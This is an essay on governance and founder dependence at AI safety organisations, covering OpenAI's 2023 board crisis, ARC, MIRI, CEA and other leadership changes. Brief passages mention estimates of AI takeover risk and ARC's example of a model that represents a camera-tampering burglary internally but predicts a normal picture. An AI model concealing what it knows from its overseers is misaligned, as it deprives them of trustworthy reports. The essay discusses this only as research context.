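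More details emerged in 2025, when Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Before the dismissal, he had written a 52-page memo for the board's three outside members, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until a majority of the board was not friendly with Altman. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people involved. He thought the process had been rushed and the board was inexperienced.

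These accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal, but it accepted that the board was entitled to dismiss him. Board members who reasonably stop believing the chief executive's reports can no longer supervise the organisation, and that can be a sufficient reason for dismissal even if nobody has broken a law or endangered a product. The board's preparation is much harder to defend. Before dismissing one of the best-known executives in the world, members should have checked the most serious claims and decided what they could tell the staff.

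### Why legal authority was not enough

The OpenAI board had undisputed authority to dismiss its chief executive. But the value of the legal entity it controlled depended on researchers, computing power and money, and the board could not prevent the loss of any of them.

Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many also trusted Altman, and the board had given them little reason to change their minds. The board's most detailed evidence came partly from Murati, who now supported his return.

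A mass resignation is usually hard to organise because each person risks being the only one to leave. Microsoft's offer largely removed that risk. Staff could expect to keep the same leader, many of the same colleagues and similar work, so their threat to leave was believable. Investors could not outvote the board, but they could refuse to invest more, and Microsoft already had extensive rights to use OpenAI's technology.

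The board could still have refused to give in. It discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, and Sutskever testified that when executives warned that the company might be destroyed, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. This is defensible in principle, since the nonprofit existed to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity and had no duty to keep a company alive. But if 700 people had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building similar systems where the nonprofit had no authority. Holding out would have made sense only if it had stopped or improved that work, which it probably would not have done.

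A fuller explanation might have persuaded some employees to wait, though it might also have failed, given the money at stake and Altman's popularity. The board's silence made it easy for staff to assume the worst about its motives.

### OpenAI's board since then

Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, when three new members also joined. That May, after Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike had left the company, the board set up a safety and security committee. Fortune (2024) reported that its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. As chief executive, Altman had an obvious conflict of interest in overseeing the company's safety, and he left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

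OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and this power no longer depends on how many shares it owns. That matters because OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chang (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*.

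Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in practice they supervise themselves. One exception is Kolter, who has a vote at the Foundation but is only an observer on the company's board, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*. Of the four directors who voted against Altman, only D'Angelo kept a seat, and he was still a Foundation director after the restructuring.

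In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. Christiano once worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both the nonprofit's and the company's boards, but the Foundation's notice describes him as a non-voting observer at the company, like Kolter.

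His influence therefore depends mainly on the safety committee, which covers the whole of OpenAI and has the final say over the release of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. This power could be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, because staff and investors would probably accept a delayed model more readily than the loss of a founder. A long delay to an important product just before or after a share listing would test that.

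Christiano did not present the appointment as an endorsement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but warned that the numbers were rough. He asked outsiders to judge AI developers by behaviour they could verify. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by November he had put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. He also said that AI companies should stop work on better algorithms "right now". Toner's much milder criticism in 2023 had helped to turn Altman against her. It is encouraging that OpenAI appointed Christiano knowing his views, but the appointment is little evidence of what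 would happen if the committee blocked a release.

### What carries over to a small nonprofit

A typical AI safety nonprofit has no investors, no product and no shares for its employees to sell. If its board dismisses the founder, staff may be angry, but they don't lose a large amount of money. No large company is likely to offer all of them jobs within three days, although AI companies might well hire the best researchers one at a time. The press may not notice the dismissal, so the board has more time to explain itself.

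A small nonprofit's main funder, however, can do some of what Microsoft did. Suppose a board dismisses the founder of a ten-person group, seven employees want to follow the founder, and the funder agrees to pay for a new organisation. Even if the board used its legal power correctly, it would keep only the name, the bank balance and three employees. Without the funder's support, the seven might stay because they need salaries.

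A board considering a dismissal therefore needs to know beforehand how the funder would react. Asking is risky, because the founder may hear of it and a board that always seeks permission gives the funder a veto. A cautious board can have one member find out whether existing grants depend on the founder staying. The board can then speak to the funder directly after it has decided but before it tells the staff. It should also have someone who has agreed to take over and knows why the founder is leaving.

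Boards can also act before they are ready to dismiss anyone. OpenAI's board went from publicly supporting Altman to dismissing him, with no intermediate step visible to outsiders or most employees. Reid Hoffman, whose traffic-light scheme has a yellow stage for doubts about a chief executive, was among the members who had left the board earlier in 2023. A warning might have given Altman time to organise against the board, as some members evidently feared. That danger is usually lower in a small nonprofit, where a written warning with a date gives the chief executive a fair chance to improve and the board a record to show staff and funders later.

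The other preparations are ordinary. Effective Ventures could have hired chief executives, checked its finances and taken advice on legal privilege before its crisis. OpenAI's board could have filled its three vacancies before it had to make its most important decision. A nonprofit with ten employees can't afford a legal department, but it can decide in advance whom to call for legal advice.

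## How far do these organisations depend on their founders?

A founder can also leave without any quarrel with the board, because of illness, exhaustion or a better job. An organisation depends on its founder to the extent that it would lose money, direction or people if the founder left. A board can reduce this dependence, but it needs to know specifically what the organisation would lose.

### What could leave with the founder

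Founder dependence has five parts, and an organisation can do well on some of them and badly on others.

| Part | What an outsider can check | What the board can check |
|---|---|---|
| Funder relationships | Whether the main funders backed the founder before this organisation existed | Who talks to each grantmaker, and whether any grant requires the founder to stay |
| Research direction | Who writes the agenda and the papers | Who last started or stopped a project without asking the founder |
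| Public reputation | Who gives the talks and interviews | Whether partners and job applicants still reply when somebody else writes to them |
| Staff loyalty | How many employees worked with the founder before | What employees say in confidence about their plans |
| Undocumented knowledge | Very little | What goes wrong when the founder is away for three weeks |

Outsiders have only weak evidence of how much an organisation depends on its founder. A founder may sign every paper out of habit, or give every talk because nobody else likes public speaking. Eliezer Yudkowsky is probably better known than MIRI, but his fame alone doesn't show what MIRI would lose without him.

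A board can most easily test how far an organisation depends on its founder when the founder takes a long holiday. The board can then see whether anyone else can approve a payment or deal with a worried partner. It will learn little about how much funders rely on the founder, because few founders go away when a large grant is up for renewal.

### An invented group of fifteen

Suppose a research group has 15 staff, including its founder, who is the chief executive. It spends $3.6 million a year, or $240,000 per person, and has $1.8 million in the bank.

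One funder provides 60% of the group's budget, and the grantmaker there has only ever spoken to the founder. If the founder left and the funder then withdrew, the remaining $1.44 million a year would pay for six people. If the group kept all its staff, it would be short of $180,000 a month and its savings would last ten months. The group is severely dependent on its founder, though ten months is enough time to make a case to other funders.

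Research direction looks less dependent on the founder, who started all three current projects but leads only one. Last year the head of research closed a fourth without asking permission. The group's public reputation clearly does depend on the founder, who gave 17 of its last 20 talks and interviews. This is less worrying than it would be for a campaign, because the group's readers are mostly specialists who know the other authors.

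A board member interviews the 14 staff in confidence. Four, including two of the seven researchers, say they would probably leave within six months of the founder's departure. The true number could be higher, since people often reconsider when their colleagues leave, or lower, since it is easier to say you would leave than to do it.

Finally, the founder takes three weeks off. Staff phone the founder 11 times, and eight of the calls are about an unwritten understanding with an AI company over which test results the group may publish. This dependence is serious, but the founder could remove most of it in a few days by writing down the terms and asking the company to confirm them.

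Averaging these five results and calling the group "moderately dependent" would be a mistake, because the main grant matters far more than the talks. If the group lost that grant, people who had planned to stay would also lose their jobs. The board should therefore find out first whether the main funder would trust the head of research, whom the funder has never met.

### What happens when a leader suddenly disappears

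A founder's contribution is hard to measure from ordinary departures. Some founders leave because the organisation is failing, and others because it is doing well enough to hand over safely. Economists have therefore looked for cases where a leader is lost for reasons unrelated to how the organisation is doing.

*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2013) examines how companies change after their founder dies. Becker and Hvide identified 341 companies that started in Norway between 1999 and 2007 and whose initial majority owner had died by the end of 2009. They matched each with a similar company that started in the same year and whose founder had not died. After the death, sales fell by about 60% and employment by about 17% relative to the matched companies. Two years later, the survival rate was about 20 percentage points lower.

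The companies' losses were modest at first and grew with time, which suggests that the founder's death did more than cause a period of confusion, from which they should have recovered. Companies close to ten years old suffered about as much as new ones. The effect was roughly half as large when the founder had owned half the shares, and a quarter as large for minority owners. Co-founders may therefore offer some protection, although a founder with a small stake may also have done less of the work.

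A later version of the study, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022), covered nearly 1,500 deaths. It drew on 73,000 firms and counted as a founder anyone who held at least 10% of the shares at the start, according to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*. The main effect on small start-ups was a higher chance of closing, while larger ones mostly survived but grew less. The death of a manager who had founded the firm did more damage than the death of one who had not, which suggests that the harm came partly from losing the founder and not only from a change of manager.

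Illness is a less severe test of dependence, because the leader usually comes back. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) compared the results of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 when the same chief executive was in hospital and when they were not. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen works, describes the firms as small and medium-sized. The absences affected profits and investment, especially in growing firms and in industries that rely on skilled people. Hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. Bennedsen and colleagues conclude that a contingency plan for the chief executive is worth having.

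Not every leader is worth keeping. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied how share prices react when chief executives die, and found that prices tend to rise when the executive was old. They think many chief executives reduce their companies' value. Nonprofit consultants use the term "founder's syndrome" for a related problem, in which founders keep control of everything after the organisation has outgrown them. An organisation can depend on its founder and also be held back by them. If a founder never lets anyone else talk to funders, for example, the organisation will struggle both while the founder stays and after they leave.

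### What carries over to a research group

Like the firms that suffered most, AI safety groups are young and often growing, and they depend almost entirely on skilled people. Losing a founder suddenly would probably harm them.

The 60% figure does not apply directly to nonprofits. Most founders who leave a nonprofit can still introduce their successor to people and answer questions about old contracts, but the Norwegian founders had died. They were also owners, so their deaths changed who owned the company as well as who ran it, which doesn't happen at a nonprofit because it has no owners.

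After a founder leaves, a firm with hundreds of customers may lose them gradually, but a nonprofit with a two-year grant may lose no income until the grant ends and then lose most of its budget at once. Its accounts would look healthy for up to two years after the departure. Income is also not a good measure of whether research is useful. A group could keep every donor and publish on schedule while its work became steadily less important, and it has no share price to reflect the decline.

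### A founder who left and came back

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) faced a milder version of this test, because its founder left for another job and remained on good terms with it. Paul Christiano started ARC in 2021. In April 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Jacob Hilton, one of ARC's researchers, took over as executive director, and Christiano returned to the job in 2026.

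ARC's best-known early problem was how to make an AI system report what it "knows". For example, if a burglar tampers with a security camera, a model that predicts what the camera will show may predict a normal picture even though it internally represents the burglary. ARC wanted a way to extract that information.

Under Hilton, ARC settled on the narrower goal of using a neural network's structure to predict how often it will do something, at least as accurately as one could by running it on many random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the appeal with a catastrophe that requires three independent things to go wrong, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Their joint probability is one in 10^18, so random testing would need roughly 10^18 runs to detect the catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each separately, with about three million runs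 in total.

The new goal led to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for simple networks with random weights. In some cases the method beat random testing by a factor of more than 100. These networks had not been trained, so the method is still a long way from being much use for understanding a real AI model.

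The staff of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) changed even more than its agenda. An older profile on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, lists Christiano, Hilton and Mark Xu as ARC's researchers. After Christiano's return, ARC listed five full-time researchers, of whom only Christiano and Hilton were in the older profile. Eric Neyman, who wrote *Competing with sampling*, was no longer listed either, so ARC could evidently replace people. It also has routines that are easier to hand over than a founder's instincts. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a guest's account of a two-week stay, describes ARC as running much like a university laboratory, with regular meetings and a ten-week trial for new researchers.

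Neyman wrote that ARC's progress in 2025 was the fastest he had seen since joining as an intern in 2022. He was recruiting at the time, so he had a reason to be enthusiastic. A later comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts by former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, said that ARC hadn't really had a clear view in 2025 of how to find explanations, but that its plan had since become much more concrete. Both accounts could be right, since a group can make quick progress on small problems before it knows how to solve the large one.

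The five parts of founder dependence look quite different from one another at ARC:

- *Funder relationships.* ARC's assets halved in 2024, to $3.7 million, which might suggest that donors lost interest. But according to Grantable's *Alignment Research Center*, it also made a single grant of $4.5 million that year, more than the whole fall. The UK AI Security Institute later helped to fund the work on random networks.
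- *Research direction.* Hilton's team chose the new goal, but their main method came from a 2022 paper that Christiano co-wrote. Christiano was also a joint senior author of the 2026 paper.
- *Public reputation.* Hilton spoke for ARC's research in public, as in the talk Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave about rare failures. Christiano remained much better known.
- *Staff loyalty.* Several researchers left over the years, but there is no sign of a mass departure in 2024.
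- *Undocumented knowledge.* Hilton had worked at ARC since before Christiano left, which must have helped. He was also its highest-paid employee in 2023, at about $299,000, according to Lucido Data's *Alignment Research Center*.

The same page shows that Christiano took no pay in 2023. An unpaid founder makes an organisation look cheaper to run than it will be under a successor, who will normally want a salary. ARC had the advantage that Christiano's successor was already on its payroll.

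ARC showed that it could operate for about two years without Christiano as a manager. But it still had his ideas throughout, so this is weak evidence about whether it could have chosen a good research direction without him.

Christiano's return may increase ARC's dependence on him again. In *Returning to ARC*, he said he would spend the next six months mainly driving the research forward, with Hilton staying as vice-president of research. He was hiring a chief of staff to handle communication, funding and everything else except research direction. If that person gets to know the funders well, ARC will depend less on Christiano's contacts than it did before 2024. ARC may also need the help because Christiano works one day a week for the US government and has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

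The board is a weaker safeguard. Its three members are Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin, so only two of them can review the founder's work. Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, and Christiano used to sit on its board.

### A founder who stayed

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has tried to spread leadership work more widely while keeping its co-founder, Dan Hendrycks, as executive director. In June 2026 it appointed Devin Kim to the new post of president. Kim was an early xAI employee who led work on research infrastructure for its Grok models. According to CAIS's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), he would lead the organisation's research mission and strategy, and deal with policymakers and the national security community.

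On paper, this covers two of the five parts almost completely. If Kim sets the research direction in practice and becomes well known in Washington, Hendrycks's departure would hurt CAIS much less. CAIS also set up the Frontier Security Institute, which works on AI and national security and may never depend much on Hendrycks. It has its own executive director, chief operating officer and head of communications. Isaac Harris, who runs it, spent 23 years in the US Navy and has his own contacts in government.

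But a job title doesn't show who makes the decisions. The announcement made Kim responsible for strategy, but it did not say what would happen if he and Hendrycks disagreed, and it did not call him a successor. The firms in the Danish hospital study also had other senior executives and still did worse without their chief executive, which is a reason for caution. Better evidence would be a large grant Kim had negotiated, or a project he had stopped against Hendrycks's advice. Six months after the appointment, it is too early to expect much of either.

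### A founder who could not save the institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005. It did some of the earliest academic work on the risks of advanced AI. It closed on 16 April 2024, while Bostrom was still its director.

FHI belonged to the university's Faculty of Philosophy. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty barred FHI from fundraising or hiring starting in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Sympathetic donors could do little to help because FHI was not allowed to accept new money. Like other university centres, FHI had no board of its own to object.

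A review of the five parts would have missed most of this. Bostrom brought FHI its reputation, and many of its staff had come to work with him, but its relationship with the faculty decided its fate. Anders Sandberg, who worked there for many years, wrote in its final report that FHI had put too little effort into university politics. Someone other than the founder might have handled those politics better. Any group inside a university or a fiscal sponsor should also ask who looks after its relationship with the host, and what it could take with it if it had to leave.

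Some of FHI's work did get out in time. The Centre for the Governance of AI began there, left in 2021 and outlived it.

### Should the organisation close when the founder leaves?

Some people think a board should not try to replace certain founders. Many small groups begin as one person's mission. They argue that once that person leaves, the group has only a name, some money and employees who need something to do. In their view, donors gave because they trusted the founder's judgement, so the honest course is to close and pass on the remaining money.

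There are good reasons for an organisation to close. A group that drifts for two years wastes money and researchers' time that would be useful elsewhere in the field. The people who would decide to continue are also poorly placed to judge, since employees want to keep their jobs and board members rarely enjoy closing an organisation.

But the argument for automatic closure assumes that nobody else has adopted the mission, which a board can check and which was false at ARC. If ARC's board had closed it in April 2024, Hilton's team might have continued elsewhere, but they would first have had to find a new employer and new grants, and Christiano would have had no organisation to return to. The Norwegian evidence doesn't support automatic closure either. A 20-point gap in survival means the founder's death caused about one company in five to fail within two years. The others either survived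 or would have failed anyway.

Closing is also hard to reverse, because it breaks up a team that may have taken years to assemble. If the board continues for six months and then closes, it has lost six months of spending. This favours a short trial, as long as the board sets the end date in advance and reserves enough money to close properly.

The trial needs a demanding test, because almost any group can produce a plausible plan when its survival is at stake. One test is whether the main funder would give the remaining team the same money if they applied as a new organisation. Another is whether somebody on the team has a research plan of their own and would be disappointed not to carry it out. If the only plan is to finish what the founder started, the board could pay for that work and then close the organisation.

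A board whose founder is leaving can also look for a programme with its own leader and funders, and help it become independent before deciding what to do with the rest of the organisation. METR began as a project inside ARC, under the name ARC Evals, and by 2024 it had an income of $13.6 million, according to ProPublica. Even if ARC had closed that year, its most successful project would have carried on under Beth Barnes.

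## What happened when AI safety nonprofits changed their leaders?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has had at least five leaders since 2000, and its best-known founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is still there. Few AI safety groups are old enough to have changed leaders so often.

### MIRI's first fifteen years

Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, the founders originally wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, which is almost the opposite of the institute's present aim. They assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe.

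Tyler Emerson ran the institute until early 2009, when Michael Vassar became president and took over management. Vassar had founded an online music licensing company and had supported the institute since it began. In MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009), he said he had helped arrange matching funds for its 2007 fundraising drive.

The next leader, Luke Muehlhauser, started as an intern. He recalled in a video for supporters that one of his first projects was writing the organisation's first strategic plan, for which he spent more than a hundred hours with everyone there. The institute was then about a decade old. It hired him as a researcher, and in 2011 the board asked him to become executive director.

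Muehlhauser was reluctant to give up research, and in 2015 he left for a research job at GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. MIRI's *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* named Nate Soares as his successor, with the board's unanimous support. Soares had attended his first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google. He had been a research fellow for a little over a year and had written or co-written a dozen papers in that time. He had run a robotics team and two volunteer theatres, but acknowledged that he had never led anything professionally.

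The handover was orderly. Muehlhauser and Soares talked at length for several weeks, Muehlhauser stayed on as an adviser and donor, and Soares took over on the day Muehlhauser started at GiveWell. The choice of Soares was riskier, because he was a talented researcher with almost no management experience. Ten months later, MIRI promoted Malo Bourgon from program management analyst to chief operating officer and second-in-command (MIRI, 2016). For the next seven years, Soares concentrated on strategy and research while Bourgon did much of the day-to-day management.

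### Bourgon's promotion

In 2017 MIRI began a new research programme that relied more on engineering than its earlier, mostly mathematical work. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

MIRI tried out Bourgon as its leader from February 2023, made the change official in June and announced it in October. The trial carried little risk because Bourgon had been second-in-command since 2016 and Soares was staying. If it had gone badly, both could have returned to their old jobs without public embarrassment. But for eight months, donors and job applicants could easily have been wrong about who was running MIRI, which admitted in its announcement that the news was "somewhat overdue".

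Three people shared power under the new arrangement:

- Bourgon became chief executive, with much more authority to make decisions than he had had before.
- Soares became president, kept his board seat and was to go on playing a central part in setting strategy.
- Yudkowsky became chair of the board. MIRI said this was to reflect the weight that his views already carried.

The three disagreed about which technical research was most promising, so the board gave each of them a separate budget for the work he favoured, while MIRI continued to fund some research as an organisation. The separate budgets were a sensible way to avoid a long argument that nobody could settle with evidence. A single research plan would have forced two of them to support work they thought unpromising when morale was already poor. But the arrangement gave Bourgon, who was supposed to be in charge, control of only part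 of the research, and two of the three people receiving money sat on the board that handed it out.

MIRI filled the jobs below Bourgon at the same time. Alex Vermeer, who had worked closely with him for over a decade, replaced him as chief operating officer, and Jimmy Rintjema became chief financial officer. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications. Filling Bourgon's old job immediately matters because a promoted deputy can easily end up doing both jobs.

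### What Soares and Bourgon said about morale

Soares described the change as largely "an enshrinement of the status quo", because Bourgon had been running things for years. But he also said morale had been low and he had not seen many hopeful paths. Growing public concern about AI had since opened new political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed to use them.

One reader asked why MIRI would want to keep the status quo if morale was low. Bourgon replied that the status quo referred only to his growing share of the management. Soares had still been in charge, with a strong influence on the culture. Most of the staff were pessimistic about humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they had most believed in and had found nothing to replace it. Both showed their despair openly, and Bourgon thought it had been hard on the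 organisation to see this from both its chief executive and its founder. He hoped he could "rally the troops" better than Soares had.

This is an unusually candid account of a predecessor who was still a colleague and a board member. It also raises the question of why the board waited. Soares led MIRI for another two and a half years after writing that its main programme had failed. The two people whose gloom was affecting the staff held two of the board's five votes, so one of the other three members would probably have had to raise the subject. In fairness to them, a new chief executive in 2021 could not have supplied the research idea MIRI lacked.

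### What MIRI did next

MIRI published its new strategy in early 2024. It thought researchers were very unlikely to learn in time how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, so its main aim became an international agreement to stop governments and companies from building it. Public communication came second, in support of that aim, and technical research came third. MIRI's tax status as a charity limited how much it could lobby, so it planned to work with organisations that were freer to do so. Bourgon had represented MIRI at a US Senate forum on AI in 2023.

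Thiergart disagreed in a footnote to the strategy. She thought MIRI's real advantage over other groups was in research, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. The plan stayed the same, but publishing a recently hired manager's dissent was a good sign for a new chief executive who wanted to change the culture.

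The communications strategy MIRI published that May was blunter, and its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide. Later that year, a member of the communications team told Roko (2024), in reply to a question, that MIRI now had a team working on technical AI governance and did much less research on making AI itself safe. They said reorganising was a large part of why MIRI had looked quiet in 2024. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares might have found it harder to write if he had still been chief executive.

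MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that the changes of leader and strategy coincided, and both owed a lot to the public reaction to ChatGPT, so the new leader did not simply cause the new strategy. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a halt to large AI projects appeared in March 2023, when Bourgon was only a month into his trial.

MIRI's earlier changes of direction didn't coincide with changes of leader either. It turned to mathematical research in 2013, more than a year after Muehlhauser took over, and to engineering in 2017, about two years after Soares did. Yudkowsky's continuous presence probably partly explains this. It gave MIRI some stability when chief executives left, but also meant that each of them had to lead while the founder was still there.

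### Five leaders in four years

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences, an online forum and other services for the effective altruism movement. It is not an AI safety group, though it has supported many people who went on to work in the field. It had five executive directors or chief executives between 2016 and 2019.

CEA's *Mistakes we've made* attributes some of the turnover to the organisation's change in 2016 from a minor umbrella body into one with projects of its own. Several more changes of leader followed "for various reasons". As a result, CEA was often between leaders and kept changing its ideas about which projects to run and what role to play in the movement. The page also says that the board sometimes gave new leaders and handovers less oversight or guidance than would have helped.

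Max Dalton became CEA's interim executive director in January 2019. If he was the fifth of the five, the other four served for about three years in total, though the first may have started before 2016. That is an average of nine months each, which is rarely long enough to finish a project. By early 2019, CEA's 20 staff were spending significant time on ten projects. CEA had promised an online platform for local groups in 2017 and cancelled it in 2018. It had also repeatedly missed the dates it set for a new round of grants, and staff sometimes promised people grants without recording the decision.

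CEA lists its leadership turnover among the underlying causes of its mistakes, but doesn't trace any particular failure to it. The organization's problems could also have caused turnover, since a chief executive who inherits ten projects, several of them late, and gets little guidance from the board has good reasons to leave.

In 2019 the trustees took part in CEA's first in-depth search for a permanent leader and confirmed Dalton in October. They also made one trustee responsible for reviewing the executive director's performance. That trustee writes a report twice a year, with comments from the other trustees, and meets the executive director regularly to discuss CEA's work and strategy.

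Naming one person was probably the most useful part of the reform, because it made somebody clearly responsible for monitoring the chief executive. Two reviews a year is also one more than Holden Karnofsky recommends. After four leaders in quick succession, the extra review seems worthwhile, since a board that reviewed its chief executive only in December could have failed to review one who served for nine months.

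The reform's limit became clearer as the charity around CEA grew. In 2020 CEA handed two of its projects, the donation platform EA Funds and the pledge campaign Giving What We Can, to leaders who reported directly to the board. This made the executive director's job more manageable but gave the board two more people to supervise. By late 2022 about a dozen project heads reported to the boards of Effective Ventures, the pair of charities to which CEA belonged. Reviewing all of them as often as CEA's director would have required seven trustees to write two dozen reviews a year.

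Dalton stayed until February 2023, so he probably served longer than his four predecessors combined. The trustees' reviews may have helped, but CEA also had fewer projects, which may have helped too. Ben West then ran CEA for a year as interim managing director while it searched for a permanent chief executive.

### Founders and directors who moved aside

Most other handovers in AI safety have been quieter. Usually a colleague takes over and the old leader keeps some role in the organisation.

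PIBBSS brings researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences into AI safety. Nora Ammann, a co-founder who had led it since 2021, left in 2024 to join an AI safety programme at ARIA, a British government research funder. She said she had not been thinking of leaving until the programme's director encouraged her to apply. Two colleagues replaced her. Dušan Nešić, who had run operations for about two years, kept that role, and Lucas Teixeira, who had joined just over eight months earlier, took charge of research.

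PIBBSS set up a board at the same time, and Ammann became one of its five members, so the new leaders could easily ask her about anything she had not written down. It would have been better to create the board a year or two earlier, so that its other members could get to know the organisation before its founder stepped down. Instead, they started by supervising two new leaders while knowing less about the organisation than Ammann did.

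Peter Wildeford gave up leadership roles at two organisations. One was Rethink Priorities, which does research on several causes for donors and nonprofits. He and Marcus Davis had led it as co-chief executives since 2018, and it grew from the two of them to more than 60 staff. Davis then became sole chief executive, and Wildeford stayed to work on AI. The announcement attributed the change to Wildeford's interests and expertise, developments in AI and opportunities for growth.

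Wildeford had also co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where he was chief advisory executive. In the second half of 2025 he became chief strategy officer and Jenny Marron became executive director, according to IAPS's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron as Executive Director*. Marron had worked at the White House National Security Council and the State Department, and had joined IAPS about a year earlier to run policy and engagement. Zoe Williams became managing director, responsible for daily operations. IAPS therefore split the top work among three people, much as MIRI had, but its co-founder was in charge of long-term strategy rather than chief executive. IAPS didn't say in the announcement whom Marron was replacing.

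The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group of about 50 people at Georgetown University. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI board members who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, had worked there since it opened in 2019. She became interim executive director on 2 September 2025 and permanent director in June 2026. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) praised her predecessor, Dewey Murdick, but didn't explain why he was leaving. It also quoted the dean of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service welcoming her appointment. CSET is part of that school, so unlike MIRI or PIBBSS, it has no independent board to choose its director.

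The Cooperative AI Foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive, starting in October 2026 (CAIF, 2026). Unusually among these cases, she was hired from outside the organization. She came from the UK AI Security Institute, where she had worked on strategy while the staff grew from dozens to hundreds.

### A director who stopped believing in the work

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to prevent suffering on an enormous scale ("s-risk"), including suffering caused by conflict between advanced AI systems. Its executive director left because he no longer thought he could tell whether this work did any good.

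In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, Clifton (2025) wrote that over the previous year he had become increasingly convinced that nobody could know whether attempts to reduce s-risk would lower or raise total suffering. The three members of the centre's conceptual research team had reached a similar view, but the board and the rest of the staff had not, so he concluded that it made no sense for him to lead the centre. He took a part-time job leading animal welfare grantmaking at Polaris Ventures and kept a part-time role at the centre, mainly to help with the handover.

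Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became interim research director. Both had first come to the centre through its summer fellowship. They said they took the arguments seriously but still believed in the mission. They also said their first task was to decide on the centre's direction. Taylor planned to spend four months considering other options before making a longer commitment.

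This handover was much harder than most. Ammann and Muehlhauser left behind people who agreed with them about their organisations' purpose, whereas Clifton left behind a research team that largely shared his doubts and new leaders who did not. His open announcement at least let donors and job applicants judge for themselves a disagreement that was the most important thing about the centre that year.

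### How long do leaders stay?

The first table lists nine completed terms with at least rough dates, from shortest to longest. It includes the Alignment Research Center (ARC), CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), all discussed earlier, and leaves out interim leaders.

| Organisation | Leader | Term | Years | Founder? | Next role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Jacob Hilton | 2024–2026 | About 2 | No | Vice-president of research at ARC |
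| ARC | Paul Christiano | 2021–2024 | About 3 | Yes | US AI Safety Institute |
| PIBBSS | Nora Ammann | 2021–2024 | About 3 | Yes | ARIA, and PIBBSS's board |
| MIRI | Luke Muehlhauser | 2011–2015 | 3.5 to 4 | No | GiveWell |
| CEA | Max Dalton | 2019–2023 | 4.1 | No | Not known |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Jesse Clifton | About 2020–2025 | About 5 | No | Polaris Ventures |
| Rethink Priorities | Peter Wildeford | 2018 to about 2024 | About 6 | Yes | AI work at Rethink Priorities and IAPS |
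| MIRI | Nate Soares | 2015–2023 | 8 | No | President of MIRI |
| FHI | Nick Bostrom | 2005–2024 | About 19 | Yes | Institute closed |

The second table adds leaders who are still in their jobs, or whose dates are too incomplete to use.

| Organisation | Leader | What is known of the term | Founder? | Next role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Tyler Emerson | Ended early 2009 | No | Not known |
| MIRI | Michael Vassar | Began early 2009 | No | Not known |
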